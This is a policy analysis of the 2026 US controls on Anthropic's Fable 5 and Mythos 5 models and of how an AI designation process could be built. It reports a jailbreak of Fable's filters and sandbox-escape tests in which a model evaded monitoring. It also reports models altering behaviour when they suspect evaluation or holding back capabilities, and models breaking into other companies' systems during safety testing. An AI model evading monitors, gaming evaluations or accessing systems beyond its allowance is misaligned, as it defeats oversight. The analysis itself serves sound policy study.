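Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Fable had identified several flaws and had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement had not mentioned. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. Anthropic also tested at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

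Anthropic also explained why a jailbreak need not expose anything dangerous. Its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that stopped only clearly harmful requests would miss some harmful ones. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and it had made Fable's margin larger than that of any earlier model. It concluded that the reported jailbreak had bypassed only blocks within this margin.

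The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence. A ban on Fable prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with something else. Suppose other models offered nine-tenths of the same help, so that the ban prevented a tenth of the harm. With the first section's numbers, officials would then need to be about 53% sure of the danger, instead of 10%, to justify the ban.

But Anthropic compared the models only on the tasks in Amazon's report, and success on those tasks does not rule out the same technique reaching a more dangerous ability. Anthropic was also judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside evidence, which also comes from Anthropic's account, is that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were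 extraordinarily strong.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the jailbreak was minor. Officials did not have those test results on 12 June, so a brief pause for testing was defensible. The 90-minute deadline and the order's worldwide reach are much harder to defend because, according to Anthropic, the order disrupted a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

### The legal grounds

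The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes two legal grounds:

- The 2018 export law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export rule lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

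Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis. But the rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. The Commerce Department has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, usually about named buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

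It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

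The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to it starts to look like transferring technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument is enough. US rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

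Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Harvard Law Review cites, suggested another theory, that a particular answer might itself be controlled information if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. It would fit some answers about weapons, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help develop.

No court decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's page *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence,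 and without process".

The controls on Fable ended after 18 days, which was good for its users. But no court had ruled on them by then, so the department was still free to send a similar letter on the same disputed grounds.

### How the controls ended

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and exempted certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This order makes sense if officials were judging risk as well as hazard, because Mythos could do more harm than Fable but the government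 knew who would be using it.

Anthropic made one technical change to Fable before the department withdrew the remaining controls. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The company made several promises as well:

- to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security;
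- to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would apparently have scored low on the first measure. There was no agreed scale in June, so officials and Anthropic had no common way to discuss how serious the problem was.

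Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The government did not publish the test that Fable 5 passed. It may have lifted the controls because the new filter removed a real danger, or because two weeks of testing showed that the danger had been small.

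### OpenAI's request from the government

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned a general launch, but officials asked for a limited one. The administration approved the wider release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

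The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice. In its view, OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" delay because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center also worries that a president could favour allies or punish critics, since nobody outside the process can see how officials decide.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it does not show that anyone threatened OpenAI. The delay lasted 12 days, and a company may have its own reasons to want a government check on a model that could help hackers. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

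### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not describe it or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Companies reviewed the framework with White House staff the next day.

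Under the order, the framework should contain a process for asking whether a model is covered, rules for protecting it while the government has access, and a way to choose trusted partners. Outsiders do not know what officials have written for each. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the August meeting discussed open-source models, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a report that the framework does not name the covered companies, the partners or the evaluation criteria.

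The secrecy makes even the basic scope uncertain. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That is close to the EU's definition, but the order mentions only cyber capabilities.

Smaller AI companies objected that the process favoured the companies it consulted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, as Nolan (2026) reported. Consulting the companies with the most advanced models is sensible because they know most about them, but their rivals could not check whether the final rules favoured those three. Private negotiation under the Wassenaar Arrangement had already produced a flawed rule on hacking tools.

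The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to its deputy director, who did not name the companies in the testing programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public therefore lost a source of independent test results while the government was setting a secret threshold.

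The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). By early December the government did not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model, though it may have designated some in private.

A private designation can work between the NSA and a developer, because they arrange access. It works less well for the hospitals and local authorities that the order is meant to help, since they need to know which models they could ask for. It also prevents anyone from checking whether two companies with similar models received the same treatment.

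### The September accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

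| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

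The accord concerns how six companies supervise their own work, and signing it does not designate any model as controlled. It does not cover dangerous models from companies that have not signed. An audit could still produce useful evidence about a model, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic itself a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026, according to Just Security, or in March, according to Wingrove and Metz. Unlike the June letter, which concerned what the public might do with two models, this label concerns whether the military can rely on a supplier.

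The dispute began over a contract in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and it considers a supplier that can influence its model after delivery a security risk. This concern is reasonable, because the supplier could change or restrict the model in the middle of an operation.

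Other AI companies can also change their models, so if that ability is the danger, the designation should cover some of Anthropic's competitors too. The government could answer that Anthropic had shown more willingness to limit military use. But then the designation would depend partly on the position Anthropic took in the negotiations, and it would be hard to separate a judgement about security from a punishment for disagreeing.

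In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

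The results conflict in practice but may be logically consistent. An official can have a plausible security reason for a designation and still make it to punish someone. A broad criterion such as "supply-chain risk" makes this more likely, because in a dispute the stronger side can usually find some fact that satisfies it. To detect this, a court has to ask why the government acted and whether it treated similar companies alike, as well as whether the criterion was met.

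Just Security noted that the feud made some observers suspect the June letter was also aimed at Anthropic. The evidence for this is weak. Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, the government lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI accepted limits on its own model at the government's request. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, an earlier quarrel shows little more than a possible motive. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other companies' models might have the same weakness.

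## What an AI designation process could borrow, and what it should avoid

When US officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no compulsory procedure designed for AI models, so they used export law. A purpose-built procedure could borrow parts of the older systems, such as temporary listings and independent expert panels, but each would need adapting because AI models differ from drugs and chemicals.

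### How a model differs from a molecule

Two competent chemists who test the same sample of fentanyl should agree on what it is. A model's measured ability depends far more on the test. Testers may give the model extra time, tools such as a web browser, or scaffolding, which is software that splits a long task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty targets in late 2025. The group automated most of the operation with custom scaffolding and a commercially available model. Officials who tested that model without scaffolding might well have put it below a threshold.

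A model's measured success rate also depends on how testers count refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, without alerting a monitoring program. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is more relevant if an attacker could remove the refusals, and the 16% figure is more relevant if the model stays as it is.

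Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so the figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid anything.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect, finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A designation body would need that estimate, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would look safer than it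 is, and one that holds back its capabilities could score below a threshold.

Safeguards can change after a designation. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 while the export controls were in force, so the product the government cleared differed slightly from the one it had restricted. A developer could also loosen a filter later because it annoys customers. A designation should therefore specify both the underlying model and its safeguards, and require a new test when either changes.

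Rivals may also catch up quickly with a designated model. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Designating one named model leaves equally capable rivals uncontrolled, whereas a drug listing covers a molecule regardless of who makes it.

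### Listing time and model progress

METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 7.5 times, or grow about 180-fold, in the 27 months that the Novichok amendment took.

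| Time | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Government access under Executive Order 14409 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | Wait before an EU reassessment | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| 12 months | Unopposed change to the chemical weapons schedules | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 27 months | Novichok amendment | 7.5 | 180-fold |
| 3 years | Slow Wassenaar listing | 10 | 1,000-fold |

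These figures measure task length, not danger, and they depend on the trend continuing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth of 180-fold would raise that to about 180 working weeks, or more than three years of full-time work for one person, which is far beyond the present evidence.

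The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that it moved by less than 10% in every variation. A change of up to 10% in either direction would put the 27-month figure somewhere between 110-fold and 320-fold.

The meaning of this growth is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Faisal also reports that models still fall short of people on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Naam extrapolated METR's trend for the length of tasks that models complete 80%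 of the time, and compared the results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the trend predicts.

Even if Naam is right, the older procedures are too slow to judge models one at a time. If task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow almost fivefold in 27 months. Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, so a 27-month review of Fable 5 would end long after most users had stopped using it.

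### Separate the scientific finding from the political decision

WHO's experts assess a drug, and governments on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote on WHO's recommendations, so anyone could see which cannabis recommendations the Commission rejected in 2020. For AI, a technical panel could publish its assessment of what a model can do and how confident its members are in that assessment, and officials could then decide whether to control the model.

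Science and policy are hard to separate completely. Deciding how much help with a cyberattack counts as dangerous is partly a value judgement. Formal separation can also fail. The US health department approved the DEA's draft on MDMA without a proper review, and a British minister dismissed David Nutt for criticising drug policy.

The separation is still useful because it shows who made which judgement. Panel members would need fixed terms, so that a minister could not remove them for an unwelcome finding. They should also be able to start a review themselves, as the EU's scientific panel can. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, so the panel could follow IARC's rule, which lets experts with a conflict of interest share what they know but take no part in the evaluation.

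### Emergency listings that expire

A temporary listing lets officials act before a full review, and an automatic end date forces them to finish the review. The DEA's emergency listings can last three years, which is far too long for an AI model. Ninety days would be more suitable, since the government needed only 18 days to test Fable 5's new safeguards and withdraw its controls.

Congress kept extending "temporary" controls on fentanyl-related substances for more than seven years. To avoid repeating this with AI, an extension should require new evidence and the agreement of a body other than the one that imposed the control. Companies and users should also be able to challenge a listing in court while it is in force, which people affected by a DEA emergency listing could not do.

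The power can do harm even with an end date, because a company that loses its customers for 90 days may not get them back. The power is also nearly useless against a model whose weights are already public, since people can keep running their copies. Officials would have to act before an open release, when they have less evidence.

### Class listings with a general ban behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and separately lists certain chemicals, including whole families, for inspection. An AI law could similarly ban anyone from supplying a model for use in an attack, and separately list dangerous abilities instead of named models. The listing would then apply to another developer's model as soon as it had the same ability.

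A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the written description of a controlled family, but nobody can tell what a model can do without testing it. A developer could therefore break a rule based on capabilities without knowing. The law could use training compute to decide which companies must run tests, and punish only those that skip the tests or ignore the results. A compute threshold would miss some small models, so officials would also need the power to order a test.

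The list would also have to be narrow. Wassenaar's control on intrusion software also affected researchers who repair software, and the US listing of fentanyl-related substances probably includes harmless chemicals. "Advanced cyber capabilities" would be too broad a category, because defenders need most of those capabilities. A description such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended networks without human help" would cover fewer legitimate uses, though still some.

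The general ban would be weaker than the list because prosecutors would have to prove intent. It would be useful mainly against someone who deliberately supplies a model that no listing covers yet.

### Graded levels

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different access to the most capable models. Companies have done this for years. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages to give people time to assess its effects.

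The decision rule in the first section shows how levels could help. Suppose that an uncontrolled danger causes a loss of 9, and that officials can choose among these controls:

| Control | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Loss if it is harmless | Best choice when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Below 5% |
| Reporting and tests | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% to 21% |
| Access for vetted users only | 4.5 | 1 | 21% to 53% |
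| Withdrawal | 9 | 6 | Above 53% |

If withdrawal were the only control, officials should withdraw a model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 40% (6/15) and do nothing below that. At a 30% chance, they would leave the model on open sale, although limiting it to vetted users would be better. WHO's committee had a similar problem in January 2020, when it had no alert level below a full emergency.

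More levels also create more boundaries to dispute, an objection Clare Wenham and colleagues raised to a traffic-light system for outbreaks. Levels work better when each one has its own consequence, as in the table, because officials then have to justify a particular control instead of a colour. RUSI also asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what people can do if a decision goes against them. Without good answers, a graded system would give officials more ways to favour one company over another.

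### Published reasons

When WHO declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026, it explained how the outbreak met each part of the definition. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic. Other developers therefore could not use the letter to check their own models for the same weakness.

Published reasons have limits, because an agency can write them after it has made up its mind, and a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a partial solution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not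 discuss.

A government could publish a similar table with each designation. Readers still couldn't check the hidden evidence, but they would know how much of the case depended on it. Judges or congressional auditors with security clearance could then ask to see that evidence.

### Scheduled review and delisting

Every AI listing should have a review date. Six months after listing would be sensible at present, because an open model may match the listed one on cyber tasks by then. Controlling the listed model would prevent little harm once attackers could use the open one. Testing methods also need regular review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December report, reports that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

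Frequent reviews take staff away from new cases and give companies more chances to lobby. They can also lead officials to loosen a control when the evidence for doing so is weak, as happened with the US limit on computer exports.

Reviewers should therefore assess separately whether the ability is still dangerous and whether the control still prevents much of the harm. If the control no longer prevents much of the harm, officials may have to lift it even if the ability is still dangerous, and put the effort into defence. China plans to delist technologies that are no longer advanced, but that criterion doesn't establish either point.

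### Research exemptions

A Schedule I listing can slow the research that could correct it. Scientists who use DOI to study the brain face new restrictions, although few people take the drug. In AI, independent testers and people who defend computer networks most need an exemption. RUSI research found that testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. But there is no agreement on how much is enough, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

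An exemption also creates a way around the control. Someone who poses as a researcher, or steals a researcher's password, could get the restricted model. Early access is commercially valuable too, so companies will want exemptions for reasons unrelated to safety.

Both problems are manageable if the exemption depends on what people do and where they do it. A tester could use the model on a secure system that records every request, without receiving a copy of the weights. This would be slower than ordinary access, but much faster than waiting for the special registration that Schedule I requires.

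### Vetoes, unweighted criteria and circular tests

Russia has used its veto to block additions to the Wassenaar lists, while a single objection to a chemical weapons listing only sends the proposal to a vote. An international body for AI should also settle objections by vote. A veto protects a country against a coalition that wants to hurt its industry, but a right of appeal could give some of that protection without letting one country block a decision. Under Executive Order 14409, developers take part voluntarily, so any developer can in effect veto a test of its own model by refusing access.

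Unweighted criteria let officials reach almost any result. US agencies applied the same eight factors to marijuana and found first that it belonged in Schedule I, and later in Schedule III. The EU's seven criteria for AI models have no weights either. Exact weights would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Critics of Nutt's drug scores made the same point about single rankings. A designation body could instead state which criteria matter most and publish worked examples, including some models it would not designate, so that companies could compare their own models with them.

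An AI designation process could create a circular test like the one that keeps drugs in Schedule I. If officials withdrew a model until its developer proved it safe, outside researchers could no longer use it, so the proof would have to come from the developer, which officials might not trust.

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer when a mistake could kill many people. Anthropic accepted that burden for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But the developer needs to know what would count as proof. When officials impose a control, they should name the test that would lift it and make sure someone independent can run that test.

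### Secret thresholds and the case for them

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the government's classified benchmark but gives the main argument for classifying it. If adversaries could study the benchmark, they might work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers might also train their models to do badly on known questions. These are serious reasons, and a public benchmark could become useless within months.

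Hickok contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or experts can later review. The executive order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. Developers without security clearance may not even know how their own models scored. Hickok also doubts that many foreign businesses will rely on models that the US government can switch off overnight, or that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify them.

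The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The government could publish the abilities it tests for, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, and how many models have done so, while keeping the test questions secret, just as schools publish a syllabus but don't reveal the exam questions until the day. RUSI notes that the EU's legal powers to demand information about a model and to evaluate it are already public.

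The pass mark is the hardest part to decide. Publishing it might help a developer stay just below it, but keeping it secret lets officials change it to favour a company. If it stays secret, auditors with clearance should regularly check that the NSA applied the same mark to everyone.

### The Federation of American Scientists

Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the executive order lets the NSA Director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes two changes:

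- The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Officials with clearance would still make the final decision.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on what each organisation does.

The first change would separate the technical finding from the decision, and the second would make early access less arbitrary. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so the system could start quickly. Their contracts also restrict outside work, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

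The assessors depend on government money, however, and the Pentagon would choose them to check the work of the NSA, one of its own agencies. The proposal therefore deals better with pressure from companies than from officials. Having a body outside the Pentagon choose the assessors would help.

### The Center for American Progress

The Center wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whichever law the president used, so officials could not avoid them by sending another export-control letter.

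The Center illustrates the danger with a hypothetical election in which an administration secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuses the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would currently prevent this.

The proposal includes expiry and publicity, two of the most useful features of the older systems, but does not specify how long "temporary" should be. Judicial review may achieve less than the Center hopes, because courts that reviewed the DEA's listings checked its authority and procedure but mostly accepted its science. An override by Congress would be a weaker check on a president whose party controls both chambers. The Center names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of these rules.

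### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposes a broader law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

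Placing evaluators inside a company would give officials better evidence than a test just before release, because the evaluators could watch a model develop. METR's experience shows that access is not enough, since Anthropic could still stop METR from publishing what it saw. A law should specify what evaluators may publish, rather than leaving that to the company.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because rich companies can more easily afford audits and evaluators, so the rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Karpf (2026) makes a related point about Amodei's earlier essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that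 commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself.

The charge of regulatory capture is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Critics can show that Anthropic might benefit, but Congress has not adopted the plan, so there is no policy change to explain. Parts of the plan would also hurt Anthropic, because a compulsory wait sets back the leading company most. Lawmakers could focus more on the plan's design than on the motives behind it. They could exempt small developers whose models lack dangerous abilities, and keep companies from choosing the thresholds or the evaluators.

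RUSI worries about capture by the government. A company that negotiates alone with officials is easy to pressure, especially if it has just received a designation such as "supply-chain risk". A common standard would give every company firmer grounds to refuse an improper demand.

### The case against any designation power

Some critics oppose licences for powerful models altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the request a model receives usually doesn't show whether the use is harmful. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or from a fraudster. They also expect attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies to fail as it becomes cheaper to build. They think such attempts would also make society dependent on those companies, whose failure would affect everyone. They would rather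 strengthen defences, for example by improving email fraud filters and fixing software flaws faster.

AISI's finding about open models suggests that a control would delay attackers by four to seven months, so it cannot replace good defences. RUSI also warns that focusing on the most advanced models can distract from basic measures such as secure logins and phishing protection.

But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. A hospital or power company that gets a model before criminals do can find and fix the flaws in its own systems first. The argument against designation is also weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program. A short, graded designation is therefore worth having for a few severe dangers, if officials use the delay to prepare for when the same ability is freely available.
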